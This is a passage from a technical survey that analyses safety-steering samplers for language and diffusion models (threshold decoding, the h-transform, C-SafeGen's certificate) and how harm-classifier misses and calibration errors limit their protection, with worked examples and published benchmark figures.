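Once an estimate of $h$ exists, a sampler can use it in several ways. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, delete every token whose estimated $h$ is below a threshold $c$ and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. They derive the rule from an optimisation problem. At each step, it is the distribution $q$ that solves

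$$\min_q\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid u)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q(a) = 0 \ \text{ whenever } \ h(ua) < c .$$

Several earlier methods impose a weaker condition, that $h$ be at least $c$ on average over the next token. The solution multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\lambda h(ua)}$, where a larger $\lambda$ means stronger steering. Operators usually fix $\lambda$ rather than $c$.

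The h-transform differs from both rules because it multiplies each token's probability by $h(ua)$ itself. It minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid u))$ minus the average of $\log h(ua)$, so a token that is certain to end badly carries an infinite penalty, whereas the exponential rule's penalty is finite. Even at $\lambda = 2$, the exponential rule favours a token that is certain to end safely over one that is certain to end badly by a factor of only 7.4.

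The two-choice example shows how the rules differ when every sampler knows $h$ exactly:

| Rule | Runs through B | Unsafe endings |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10% | 5.9% |
| h-transform | 5.3% | 0 |
| Exponential, $\lambda = 2$ | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| Exponential, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.08% | below 0.001% |
| Threshold, $c = 0.4$ | 10% | 0 |
| Threshold, $c = 0.6$ | 0 | 0 |

The threshold rule is perfectly safe at both settings, but no value of $c$ gives the correct 5.3%. With $c = 0.4$ it behaves like token masking, and with $c = 0.6$ it discards every safe answer that passes through B. The exponential rule can come close to 5.3%, but only at a value of $\lambda$ that lets some unsafe endings through. Neither rule has the cancellation that makes the h-transform exact, so these distortions can build up from token to token over a long text.

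Einbinder and colleagues prove that if $h$ is exact, their sampler's chance of a safe ending is at least $c$ from every state it can reach. The chance is in fact 1, because a finished answer has $h = 0$ or $h = 1$, so any threshold above zero blocks the last token of every unsafe answer. The sampler also never runs out of permitted tokens after the first step. The value of $h$ at the current text is the average of $h$ over the next tokens, so if that average is at least $c$, at least one next token has $h \geq c$. Any unsafe text the sampler produces in practice must therefore come from an error in $\hat h$ or a shortcut in the implementation.

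### Limiting unnecessary interventions

The main attraction of the threshold rule is that it often does nothing. An intervention is unnecessary if the sampler deletes a token from an answer that would have ended safely. For a prompt whose answers are safe with probability $P(S)$, Einbinder and colleagues show that the share of safe answers affected is at most

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-P(S)}{P(S)} .$$

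The proof uses the same unsafe odds, $(1-h)/h$, that appear in the safe denoiser. Among runs that end safely, these odds are a martingale. They start at $(1-P(S))/P(S)$, and a non-negative martingale that starts at $m$ reaches $k$ with probability at most $m/k$. A run falls below the threshold only if its odds exceed $(1-c)/c$. In the two-choice example with $c = 0.6$, the bound says at most 9.4% of safe runs fall below the threshold, and the true share is 5.3%, the safe runs that pass through B.

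This proof requires the exact $h$. For a learned $\hat h$, Einbinder and colleagues choose the threshold $c$ from data instead. They let the unmodified model answer a set of prompts, keep the safe answers, and record the lowest value of $\hat h$ along each one. They then set $c$ so that this lowest value falls below it for only a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of the safe answers. If new prompts come from the same source, the sampler interferes with at most a fraction $\alpha$ of safe answers on average, however poor $\hat h$ is.

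The guarantee limits how often the sampler disturbs safe answers, but not how often it lets unsafe ones through. A poor $\hat h$ can therefore miss unsafe answers without violating it. If $\hat h$ were pure noise, the sampler would still stay within $\alpha$ but would give no protection.

### How errors in the estimate affect each rule

Einbinder and colleagues argue that the threshold rule is also more robust to errors in $\hat h$. Suppose every estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the truth. An error changes the rule's output only if it moves a token's estimate across $c$, so the errors have no effect if no token has $h$ within $\epsilon$ of $c$. If 30% of the permitted probability lies just above $c$, errors can change the next-token distribution by 0.3 in total variation distance, or by more if a lot of probability also lies just below $c$.

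For the exponential rule, the change is at most $\tanh(\lambda\epsilon/2)$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is 0.10 for $\lambda = 2$ and 0.46 for $\lambda = 10$. By the same proof, if every estimate in the h-transform is within a factor $r$ of the true $h$, the change is at most $(r-1)/(r+1)$. An error of 0.1 therefore causes a change of at most 0.06 where all the candidates have $h$ near 0.9, but the change can reach 0.5 where $h$ is 0.05 and the estimate is 0.15. Weighting by $\hat h$ is most sensitive to errors where harm is likely, which is also where the correct choice of token matters most.

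A second result compares how safe the chosen token is on average under the threshold rule and the exponential rule. It assumes that the errors push every estimate towards the threshold by $\epsilon$, that the unmodified model's average $h$ is below $c$, and that the exponential rule adjusts $\lambda$ at each step so that its estimated average is exactly $c$. Let $M$ be the probability that the threshold rule picks a token whose true $h$ is below $c$, and $P$ the probability that the exponential rule picks one whose true $h$ is above $c$. The threshold rule's average $h$ is then higher by at least $2\epsilon(1-M-P)$, so it is safer on average whenever $M + P < 1$.

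However, this comparison doesn't isolate robustness. The threshold rule requires every token to reach $c$, while the exponential rule requires only the average to do so. The threshold rule is therefore ahead even when $\hat h$ is perfect. In one simulation, the values of $h$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $c$ is 0.65. Without errors, the threshold rule leads by about 0.18. Einbinder and colleagues report a lead of 0.172 for errors of 0.05 and 0.111 for errors of 0.20, so larger errors of this kind reduce the lead.

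Their test on real models shows a similar pattern. They added random noise to $\hat h$ at five levels and counted harmless answers on three datasets. The threshold rule gave more harmless answers than the exponential rule in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, 93.5% of the threshold rule's answers were harmless without noise and 87.5% at the highest noise level, while the exponential rule had 79.5% at both. Noise had little effect on the exponential rule because the rule barely steered the model. With $\lambda = 0.2$, it could favour one token over another by at most 22%. The test therefore shows that the threshold rule remains useful with a noisy $\hat h$, but not that noise harms it less than the exponential rule.

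### What value-filtered decoding achieves in practice

For the main experiments, Einbinder and colleagues trained a small network on the activations of three language models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. It learned from the final labels of the models' own answers, as in the martingale loss, but the loss gave unsafe answers more weight because they were rare. That weighting alone shifts the best prediction away from $h$, turning a true value of 0.9 into 0.79. The network distinguished safe from unsafe answers well, scoring a random safe answer higher than a random unsafe one about 95% of the time. But its estimates differed from the observed frequencies by 13 to 20 percentage points on average.

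The strongest argument for deleting tokens rather than weighting them by $\hat h$ is that deletion tolerates more kinds of error in $\hat h$. The threshold rule only needs $\hat h$ to put tokens on the correct side of $c$, and the calibration step corrects for any distortion that preserves their order. Weighting requires the values of $\hat h$ to be correct up to a constant factor.

When the sampler improves safety, it also changes many answers. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that includes harmful requests, 84% of the unmodified model's answers were harmless. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the sampler left 83% of answers unchanged but did not improve safety, since 83.0% of all answers were harmless. With $\alpha = 0.45$, 93.5% were harmless, but only 44% were unchanged. Exact conditioning can be done by changing only the 16% of answers that were harmful, for example with rejection sampling,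 which returns the first draw whenever it is safe.

Some interventions made the output more harmful. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the unmodified model declined and suggested legal alternatives, but after the sampler replaced one word of that refusal, the new continuation began to describe the device. The sampler tries at most 40 candidate tokens per step. If all of them fall below the threshold, it takes the one with the highest $\hat h$, so its output can contain tokens that the rule forbids. Llama-3.1-8B both supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the evaluation misses any harms that Llama overlooks. It agreed with the researchers on 91.4% of 280 answers.

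If $\hat h$ is accurate, weighting by $\hat h$ is the only one of these rules that removes unsafe answers and keeps the safe ones in proportion. Weighting is also gradual, so a slightly risky token becomes slightly less common, whereas a threshold of 0.6 treats scores of 0.61 and 0.99 alike and forbids 0.59. Weighting is the better choice when $\hat h$ is well calibrated and faithfulness matters. A threshold is preferable when $\hat h$ ranks texts reliably but is not well calibrated, or when the operator needs to limit how often the sampler is altered.

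### C-SafeGen's certificate

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) works with sentences rather than tokens. Its sampler writes one claim at a time, usually up to a full stop or a new line, and runs a harm classifier on the text so far. If the classifier flags the text, the sampler deletes the latest claim and writes another. If the replacements keep being flagged, it perturbs the model's stored activations to get different text. On average this took about 7 seconds per answer, compared with more than 40 for generating ten answers and choosing the safest.

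Kang and colleagues state a theorem that, without the perturbations, this procedure samples exactly from the conditional law. They assume that once a partial text is unsafe, every continuation of it is unsafe too. The two-choice example meets this assumption but contradicts the theorem. Neither A nor B is unsafe in itself, so the classifier accepts both, and the sampler chooses A with probability 0.9 instead of the conditional law's 0.947. At the second claim, it redraws until the ending is safe, which makes it equivalent to the blocking sampler.

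The proof wrongly uses the same normalising constant for all texts. Redrawing a claim until the classifier accepts it divides the claim's probability by the chance of acceptance at that point, which is 0.99 after A and 0.5 after B. Restarting the whole text after every rejection would fix this, because the procedure would then be rejection sampling that stops early on texts bound to be rejected. C-SafeGen checks only whether the text is already unsafe, so it replaces $h$ with 1 for every partial text that the classifier accepts.

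The certificate doesn't depend on this theorem. It treats the sampler as a black box, runs it on $n$ test prompts, and averages the classifier's risk scores, each equal to one minus the safe score. From this average $\bar r$, standard concentration inequalities give an upper bound $b$ on the expected score for new prompts. One version of the bound solves

$$\bar r \,\log\frac{\bar r}{b} + (1-\bar r)\,\log\frac{1-\bar r}{1-b} = \frac{\log(1/\epsilon)}{n} ,$$

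where $\epsilon$ is the permitted probability that the bound fails. Even if all of 1,000 test answers have a risk score of zero, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.3%. Certifying a rate of one in a million would take about three million prompts. A second theorem uses the same inequalities to select settings of the sampler that stay below a chosen limit. In the experiments the limit was 0.10, and all the settings tested stayed below it.

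The theorem as printed refers to the risk of a single answer, but the proof certifies only the average risk over prompts, as measured by the classifier's own score. A harmful answer with a safe score of 0.99 adds just 0.01 to the total before dividing by $n$. When the sampler uses the same classifier to decide which claims to redraw, it selects for text that the classifier scores as safe, so the certified figure can fall while the real rate of harm stays the same. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends on the quality of the classifier.

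The bound also requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The test prompts in the experiments included adversarial suffixes, which are strings optimised to break the model's safety training. If attackers switch to a method that the test prompts didn't include, the certificate no longer applies.

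## What a harm classifier's misses leave in the output

A miss is an unsafe output to which the harm classifier gives a high safe score. Misses weaken not only C-SafeGen's certificate but also any sampler that relies on the classifier, even one that carries out the h-transform perfectly. To see how much harm they let through, suppose that every intermediate step is exact and only the final judgement comes from a classifier. (In a diffusion model, errors in the gradient would come on top.)

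### The residual unsafe rate

With the safe score $c(x)$ of each finished output in place of the correct 1 or 0, the h-transform produces each output with probability

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{\mathbb{E}[c]} ,$$

where the average $\mathbb{E}[c]$ is over the unmodified generator's outputs. An unsafe output disappears only if its score is exactly 0. With a score of 0.3, it keeps 30% of its original weight.

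Let $\beta$ be the mean score of the unsafe outputs, and let $\alpha$ be the amount by which the mean score of the safe outputs falls short of 1. The unsafe outputs then have a total weight of $\delta\beta$ and the safe ones $(1-\delta)(1-\alpha)$. The residual unsafe rate is the first weight divided by the sum of the two:

$$r = \frac{\delta\beta}{\delta\beta + (1-\delta)(1-\alpha)} .$$

The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

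$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha} .$$

Whatever the base unsafe rate, the classifier multiplies the odds of an unsafe output by $\beta/(1-\alpha)$.

In the two-choice example, 0.9% of runs end unsafely through A and 5% through B. Suppose the classifier gives every safe output a score of 0.98, A's unsafe output 0.1 and B's unsafe output 0.6. The unsafe outputs then have a total weight of $0.009 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.6 = 0.0309$, and the safe ones have $0.941 \times 0.98 = 0.9222$. The residual unsafe rate is therefore about 3.2%, compared with 5.9% without steering, and 97% of the remaining unsafe outputs come through B. The classifier's errors also raise B's value in the recursion from 0.5 to 0.79, so the sampler chooses B at the first step in 8.3% of runs instead of 5.3%.

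When harm is rarer, with $\delta = 0.001$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.02$, the same calculation gives about 3.1 unsafe outputs in 10,000 after conditioning, compared with 10 in 10,000 before.

The formula applies to each prompt separately, and an average over prompts can hide the bad cases. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models a similar situation, in which a single imperfect checker judges answers to both easy and hard tasks. With a classifier that has $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.02$, one output in 10,000 is unsafe for a prompt with $\delta = 0.001$. For a prompt with $\delta = 0.9$, 48% are unsafe, because safe outputs are so rare that the misses are almost as common. If the system rejected outputs at random in proportion to their scores and sent a refusal after each rejection instead of trying again, only 9% of its replies to that prompt would be unsafe.

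### Why average accuracy hides misses

When $\delta = 0.001$, safe outputs are about a thousand times as common as unsafe ones, so accuracy mostly measures errors on safe outputs. A classifier that gives every output a score of 1 is 99.9% accurate even though it removes nothing ($\beta = 1$, $\alpha = 0$). A second classifier that passes 1% of unsafe outputs and rejects 2% of safe ones is only 98% accurate, but it reduces the unsafe rate to about one in 100,000.

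The same problem affects the root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$, defined by $\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(c - \mathbf{1}_S)^2\big]$, where $\mathbf{1}_S$ is the correct label. On an unsafe output the correct label is 0, so the error is $c$ itself. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the unsafe weight before renormalising satisfies

$$\delta\beta = \mathbb{E}[c\,\mathbf{1}_U] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[c^2\,\mathbf{1}_U]}\,\sqrt{P(U)} \le \varepsilon\sqrt{\delta} .$$

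Renormalising divides this weight by $\mathbb{E}[c]$, which is at least $1-\delta-\varepsilon$. In the two-choice example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.136 and the bound is 0.033, which is close to the true weight of 0.0309 because B's unsafe outputs cause almost all of the error.

The unsafe weight can never exceed $\delta$, so the bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is below $\sqrt{\delta}$, which is about 0.032 for $\delta = 0.001$. Guaranteeing an unsafe weight of at most one in 100,000 from $\varepsilon$ alone would require an $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.0003. Scores of 0.98 on the safe outputs do no damage, but they already make $\varepsilon$ about 60 times too large. The requirement is much easier to state in terms of $\beta$, which can be at most about 1%.

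Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the same measure of error to prove a limit for every method that selects among a generator's outputs with an imperfect score. In the worst case, the method's average true quality is lower than a comparison sampler's by at least $\tfrac14\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, where $C$ is the average ratio, over the comparison sampler's outputs, between its probabilities and the generator's. When the comparison sampler is the conditional law, $C$ is $1/P(S)$, so the same error can lower quality more when safe outputs are rare. The result applies only when $C$ is at least 16, which for the conditional law means that at most one output in 16 is safe.

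### Thresholds and powers of the score

Many systems apply a threshold to the score instead of using it as a weight. The formula for the residual unsafe rate still holds, but $\beta$ is now the miss rate, the share of unsafe outputs that pass, and $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of safe outputs that fail. Kang and colleagues, for example, define C-SafeGen's target as the generator's distribution restricted to the outputs that the classifier accepts. Even a sampler that matched this target exactly would still produce the unsafe outputs that the classifier misses.

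Drawing more samples doesn't lower the residual unsafe rate. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models that check solutions, shows that redrawing until the checker accepts an answer gives an accuracy equal to the checker's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. For a harm classifier, this precision is one minus the residual unsafe rate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that, for a fixed number of draws, the chance of returning a correct answer is exactly the precision multiplied by the chance that at least one draw passes. Only the second factor grows with more draws.

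A stricter threshold lowers the miss rate and raises the false-alarm rate. The ROC curve plots this tradeoff. According to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), this curve and the generator's coverage of good outputs determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible one.

Another option is to weight each output by $c^k$, with $k$ above 1, which penalises low scores more heavily. The results depend on how highly the classifier scores the unsafe outputs it misses. The table shows the residual unsafe rate in the two-choice example for two possible scores of B's unsafe output, with the other scores unchanged.

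| Rule | B's unsafe output scores 0.6 | B's unsafe output scores 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Weight $c$ | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Weight $c^{10}$ | 0.04% | 5.6% |
| Weight $c^{100}$ | practically 0 | 12.8% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Threshold 0.985 | no output passes | 100% |

If the missed unsafe output has a score of 0.6, raising the scores to a higher power and setting a stricter threshold both work well, because every safe output scores higher than every unsafe one. If the miss has a score of 0.99, it scores higher than the safe outputs, so a higher power makes the sampler more likely to produce it. From the 17th power on, the sampler is less safe than the unmodified generator.

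The same thing can happen when a system generates many answers and returns the highest-scoring one. Iyengar shows that as the number of answers grows, the chance that the returned answer is correct approaches the precision among the highest-scoring answers, which can be higher or lower than the average precision. On a set of school mathematics problems, Huang, Block and colleagues found that generating more answers first raised and then lowered the accuracy of the returned answer, while its score kept rising.

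No rule based on the score alone can remove misses with a score of 1 if it never gives a higher score a lower weight. Suppose the rule gives an output with score $c$ the weight $g(c)$, and a share $m$ of the unsafe outputs score 1. These outputs have a total weight of $\delta\, m\, g(1)$, while the safe outputs have at most $(1-\delta)\,g(1)$, so

$$r \ge \frac{\delta m}{\delta m + 1 - \delta} .$$

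For $\delta = 0.001$ and $m = 0.1$, at least one output in 10,000 remains unsafe, whatever the threshold or power. A second judge can lower this minimum only if it gives those outputs lower scores. That is far from certain, since Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems got past at least six of eight language-model judges.

### What calibration does and does not provide

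For a half-finished output, a calibrated estimate of $h$ is exactly what the h-transform needs, because the outcome is still random. A finished output is already safe or unsafe, so any score between 0 and 1 is an error, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Suppose that a fraction $c$ of the outputs with score $c$ are safe. Then the unsafe weight is the average of $c(1-c)$, and

$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[c(1-c)]}{\mathbb{E}[c]} .$$

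A classifier that gives every output a score of 0.999 is perfectly calibrated when $\delta = 0.001$, but it leaves the unsafe rate at 0.001.

Calibration is more useful with a threshold. If a perfectly calibrated classifier accepts only outputs that score above 0.99 for safety, at most 1% of the accepted outputs are unsafe. But a target of one unsafe output in 100,000 requires a threshold of 0.99999 and scores accurate to the fifth decimal place, and researchers typically measure calibration errors of around 10 percentage points.

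In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 harm classifiers, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on seven benchmarks they had not used to train it. The average calibration error ranged from 8.75 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard to 25.8 for a small version of Granite Guardian. Llama Guard 3's error also varied with the material, from 2.5 points on one collection of answers to 26.6 on another. The mean squared error ranged from 0.08 to 0.21, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ between 0.29 and 0.46. If these values also held for a generator with $\delta = 0.001$, the bound $\varepsilon\sqrt{\delta}$ would be at least nine times $\delta$ and would therefore guarantee nothing. But benchmarks contain far more harmful text than ordinary output, so the error on a real generator's outputs could be quite different.

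The share of harmful text also affects what a score means. LLaDA-Guard compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" explain a text, then converts the comparison into a probability by assuming that both labels are equally common. Suppose it gives a text a safe score of 0.3. If only one output in 1,000 is unsafe, the odds that the text is safe are 999 times higher, and the score calibrated to that rate is 0.998. Weighting by the original score removes 70% of the text's weight, while weighting by the calibrated score would remove about 0.2%.

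A common method of calibration has a similar effect. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) found that all six general-purpose language models tested on content moderation were overconfident. Dividing each model's log-odds by a fitted temperature reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts. This weakens the protection from a sampler that weights by $c$. With a temperature of 6, close to several of the fitted values, the score of a correctly recognised unsafe output rises from 0.01 to 0.32, and the score of a typical safe output falls from 0.99 to 0.68. The unsafe output then has almost half the weight of the safe one, instead of about a hundredth.

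A classifier can also be well calibrated to the wrong standard. For instance, ProbGuard's low calibration error shows that it predicts the verdicts of the judge Huang and colleagues trained to label its data, including the wrong ones.

### Measured miss rates

Hu tested four dedicated harm classifiers on six benchmarks, with about 200 texts from each, half of them harmful. The last two columns of the table apply the measured rates to a generator with $\delta = 0.001$.

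| Classifier | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy at $\delta = 0.001$ | Unsafe outputs left per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 96.2% | 5.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 95.2% | 3.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 86.9% | 1.3 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 81.3% | 2.1 |

Of the four classifiers, ShieldGemma would be the most accurate but would leave the most unsafe outputs, about half of the original 10. WildGuard would leave the fewest, though its accuracy would be only 86.9%. The figures for WildGuard and Aegis may be too favourable, because each one's training data overlap with one of the benchmarks.

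General-purpose models differed even more. Llama-3.1-8B missed 7.7% of the harmful texts but flagged 84.8% of the harmless ones, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54.1% of the harmful texts but flagged only 9.8% of the harmless ones. Small changes to the question could reverse which error a model made more often. Hu asked each model to choose between option A, "flag", and option B, "do not flag". In a test of moral judgement, swapping the letters cut OLMo's miss rate from 80% to 2% and raised its false-alarm rate from 3% to 73%.

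A miss rate also depends on the generator whose outputs the classifier judges. Iyengar found that on three collections of programming problems, the tests accepted a larger share of the wrong programs written by more capable models. If harm classifiers behave similarly, an operator who upgrades the generator has to measure $\beta$ again.

Some errors come from the user's request rather than the answer. Lek and colleagues paired each safe answer with both a safe request and an unsafe one. Qwen3Guard flagged 42 percentage points more of the answers when the request was unsafe, and LLaDA-Guard flagged 6 points more. If an unsafe request reduces every answer's score by the same factor, that factor cancels in $c/\mathbb{E}[c]$, so weighting by $c$ isn't affected. But the lower scores may cause a fixed threshold to reject every answer to that request, including a refusal.

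### Kinds of harm absent from training

Miss rates tend to be highest for kinds of harm that a classifier was not trained to recognise. Hu found that ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed most of the harmful texts in BeaverTails, a benchmark with 14 categories. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that classifiers that did well on well-known benchmarks did poorly on a more detailed set of categories based on what moderators need in practice. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which tests classifiers against the written policies of particular platforms and industries, also found large differences between categories. Although its data contain equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, the classifiers tended to err by letting harmful texts through rather than by flagging safe ones.

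The gap is widest for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using other software. Most harm classifiers are trained to recognise harmful text, but an agent can cause harm through a series of actions that look ordinary. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on a curated set of harmful content and on violations of an agent's policy. The classifier missed 15% of violations in the first test, with a false-alarm rate of 9%, and 46% in the second, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. According to the odds formula, the classifier would divide the odds of an unsafe output by six in the first case and by two in the second.

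Other tests used records of complete agent runs. *StepGuard* (2026) measured the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful runs that a classifier finds with the share of flagged runs that are harmful. Across three benchmarks, Qwen3Guard averaged 19.1 out of 100 and Llama Guard 3 averaged 15.7, compared with 84.4 for the general-purpose model GPT-5.4. In *BraveGuard* (2026), Qwen3Guard missed 89.2% of the harmful runs in one collection and 99.0% in another, so filtering with it would leave the unsafe rate almost unchanged. Further training on agent runs raised Qwen3Guard's accuracy on the first collection from 55.3% to 86.4%, so classifiers can learn to recognise this kind of harm once their developers know about it.

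But someone has to notice the new kind of harm first. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that the Chinese security company Sangfor runs for its customers. Requests about a new kind of harm can be worded so normally that the classifier misses them. Sangfor learns of most such gaps from customers, such as a bank that noticed requests for help with gambling getting through. Its team also looks for groups of at least 30 conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data, which specialists then review. Once the team confirms a gap, the system takes 16 to 24 hours to produce an updated classifier. Until then, outputs containing the new harm may score close to 1, and no threshold or power removes them.

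### When people disagree about what is safe

Some apparent misses are disagreements about which outputs are safe. Suppose 0.1% of a generator's outputs are harmful by any standard and another 0.5% are acceptable for adults but not for children. If a classifier applies the adult standard perfectly, the h-transform removes only the first group. By the children's standard, about 0.5% of the remaining outputs are unsafe. A more accurate classifier wouldn't change this, because the two standards define different safe sets $S$.

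Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EGS*, built a safety system for schools and compared it with Qwen3Guard. On one benchmark of harm to pupils, its F1 score was 0.950, compared with 0.724 for Qwen3Guard. On XSTest, a general benchmark that contains many harmless but suspicious-looking questions, it scored 0.904, below Qwen3Guard's 0.951. Fei and colleagues attribute the lower score to their stricter standard, under which some questions acceptable for adults need a teacher's guidance. These interventions count as errors on XSTest.

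Benchmark labels can also differ from those a careful reader would assign under the same written policy. Hu had two language models from different companies relabel 150 texts. On the 25 texts from the Aegis benchmark, the models agreed closely with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), but less closely with the benchmark's labels, with kappas of 0.68 and 0.61. A classifier that applied the policy as these models did would therefore appear to make many errors on Aegis, though the exact values are uncertain because the sample is so small.

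A classifier may miss harmful text because the category is unclear. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) tested classifiers with between 4 million and 8 billion parameters, and all of them found only about 14% of the examples in a category called "harmful advice". Since size made no difference, the paper attributes the misses to the category's definition, which overlaps with both harmless advice and the harmful acts that the advice concerns. It recommends narrowing the definition to specialist advice and moving advice on committing a particular act to the category for that act.

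Averaging annotators' votes doesn't settle such disagreements. If seven of ten annotators consider an output safe, a classifier trained on their votes may give it a score of 0.7. The sampler then produces it at about 70% of its original frequency, although seven annotators wanted to keep it and three wanted to remove it altogether. The operator has to decide whether the output belongs in $S$ before anyone can say whether a high score for it is a miss.

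## Why an accurate classifier can steer in the wrong direction

A diffusion sampler can steer in the wrong direction even if the harm classifier that labelled its training data makes no mistakes. The sampler follows the gradient of $\log \hat h$, which can be wrong even where $\hat h$ is close to $h$. We call the difference between the gradients of $\log h$ and $\log \hat h$ the steering error.

A small ripple is enough to cause a large one. Suppose the state is a single number $x$, the true $\log h$ rises with slope 0.5, and the estimate is

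$$\hat h(x) = h(x)\,\big(1 + 0.01 \sin(1000\,x)\big) .$$

This estimate is never off by more than 1%, so testing its predictions would reveal almost no error. But the ripple adds about $10\cos(1000x)$ to the slope of $\log \hat h$, so the estimated slope swings between about $-9.5$ and $10.5$ and has the wrong sign at 48% of positions. In general, a ripple of relative height $a$ and frequency $n$ changes the value by a factor of at most $1+a$ but changes the slope by up to about $an$. A lower but finer ripple can therefore make the slope less accurate even as the values become more accurate.

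### Errors where h is small

The gradient of $\log h$ equals $\nabla h / h$, so the same error changes the push more where a safe ending is unlikely. For example, where $h$ has slope 0.05, estimating an $h$ of 0.9 as 0.91 makes the push about 1% too weak, but estimating an $h$ of 0.01 as 0.02 halves it. An error of 0.02 in $\nabla h$ changes the push by about 0.02 when $h$ is 0.9 and by 2 when $h$ is 0.01. Squared error penalises the two wrong estimates of $h$ equally. Cross-entropy penalises the second about five times as heavily, which is still far less than the difference in their effects on the push.

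*WEIRDO* (2026) shows theoretically that learned guidance converges to the exact guidance more slowly the closer a finished sample's weight may come to zero. Small values can matter less in practice. Jaiswal and Farooque add a small constant to $\hat h$ before taking the logarithm, which limits the strength of the guidance where $\hat h$ is close to zero. On handwritten digits, varying this constant from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-2}$ left the success rate at about 95%. This is probably partly because the sampler can start steering before $h$ becomes tiny. At noise level 50 of 1,000, $\hat h$ was below 0.01 for 89% of test states, but from level 700 upwards it was below 0.01 for none.

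The learned gradient in that test pointed only roughly in the right direction. Jaiswal and Farooque compared it with a reference that they estimated by running the generator to the end from the same states. From noise level 400 upwards, the mean cosine between the two was 0.47 to 0.54, an angle of about 60 degrees. Some of that gap is noise in the reference. Even so, a sampler can evidently succeed when its guidance is partly misaligned.

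Taking the logarithm also distorts estimates that are correct on average. Some methods simulate a few endings from the current state, average their rewards and differentiate the logarithm of the average. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) shows that this overshoots even when the data are Gaussian and the reward is a simple quadratic peaking at a target point. At one setting, exact guidance moves the mean two thirds of the way to the target and reduces the variance to a third of its original value. With a single simulated ending per step, by the paper's formulas, the mean moves 108% of the way and the variance falls to 14%. Simulating more endings reduces the error only very slowly, and scaling the reward down by a constant doesn't restore the right distribution.

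Estimates that differentiate the judge's score fail completely when the judge only answers yes or no, because the score's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that if two groups of outputs are equally common and only one is acceptable, the guided sampler still produces unacceptable outputs half the time. The estimator of Zhu and colleagues avoids this failure because it doesn't differentiate the score.

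### Low loss with a large steering error

*Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) generalizes the ripple example into a theorem. The paper measures a classifier's error by the KL divergence of its predicted label probabilities from the true ones, averaged over noisy states. The cross-entropy loss is this divergence plus a constant that depends only on the data, so ordinary training reduces the divergence.

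Their Theorem 3.1 assumes only that the true probability of the desired label is differentiable and that the label is uncertain at some of the states that matter. Under these assumptions, there is a sequence of classifiers whose KL divergence goes to zero while the mean squared steering error does not. Where the true probability is below some fixed level under 1, the $n$th classifier multiplies it by $1 + a_n \sin(n x_1)$, where $x_1$ is the first coordinate, and rescales the other labels' probabilities so that the total remains 1. The KL divergence is at most of order $a_n$, while the mean squared steering error is of order $(n a_n)^2$. Choosing $a_n = 1/n$ keeps the steering error roughly constant, and choosing $a_n = 1/\sqrt n$ makes it grow without limit.

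Sahu and colleagues checked this on 50-dimensional Gaussian states with two labels. The true probability of the desired label was $0.5 + 0.3\tanh(x_1)$, and they added the ripple wherever that probability was below 0.7.

| Ripple height | Classifier KL, from $n=10$ to $n=1000$ | Mean squared steering error |
|---|---|---|
| $1/n$ | $2\times10^{-3}$ to $2\times10^{-7}$ | about 0.343 throughout |
| $1/\sqrt n$ | $2\times10^{-2}$ to $2\times10^{-3}$ | about 4 to about 300 |

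A steering error of 0.343 is large for this problem. The true gradient has a mean square of only about 0.18, so a classifier that gave every state the same probability, and therefore didn't steer at all, would have about half the error. But its KL divergence would be about 0.07, hundreds of thousands of times that of the best rippled classifier, so choosing the classifier with the lower loss would mean choosing the one that steers worse.

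Sahu and colleagues also compared ripples of four heights at matched KL divergence. The steering error still differed substantially and was smallest for the ripple whose slope approached zero as $n$ grew.

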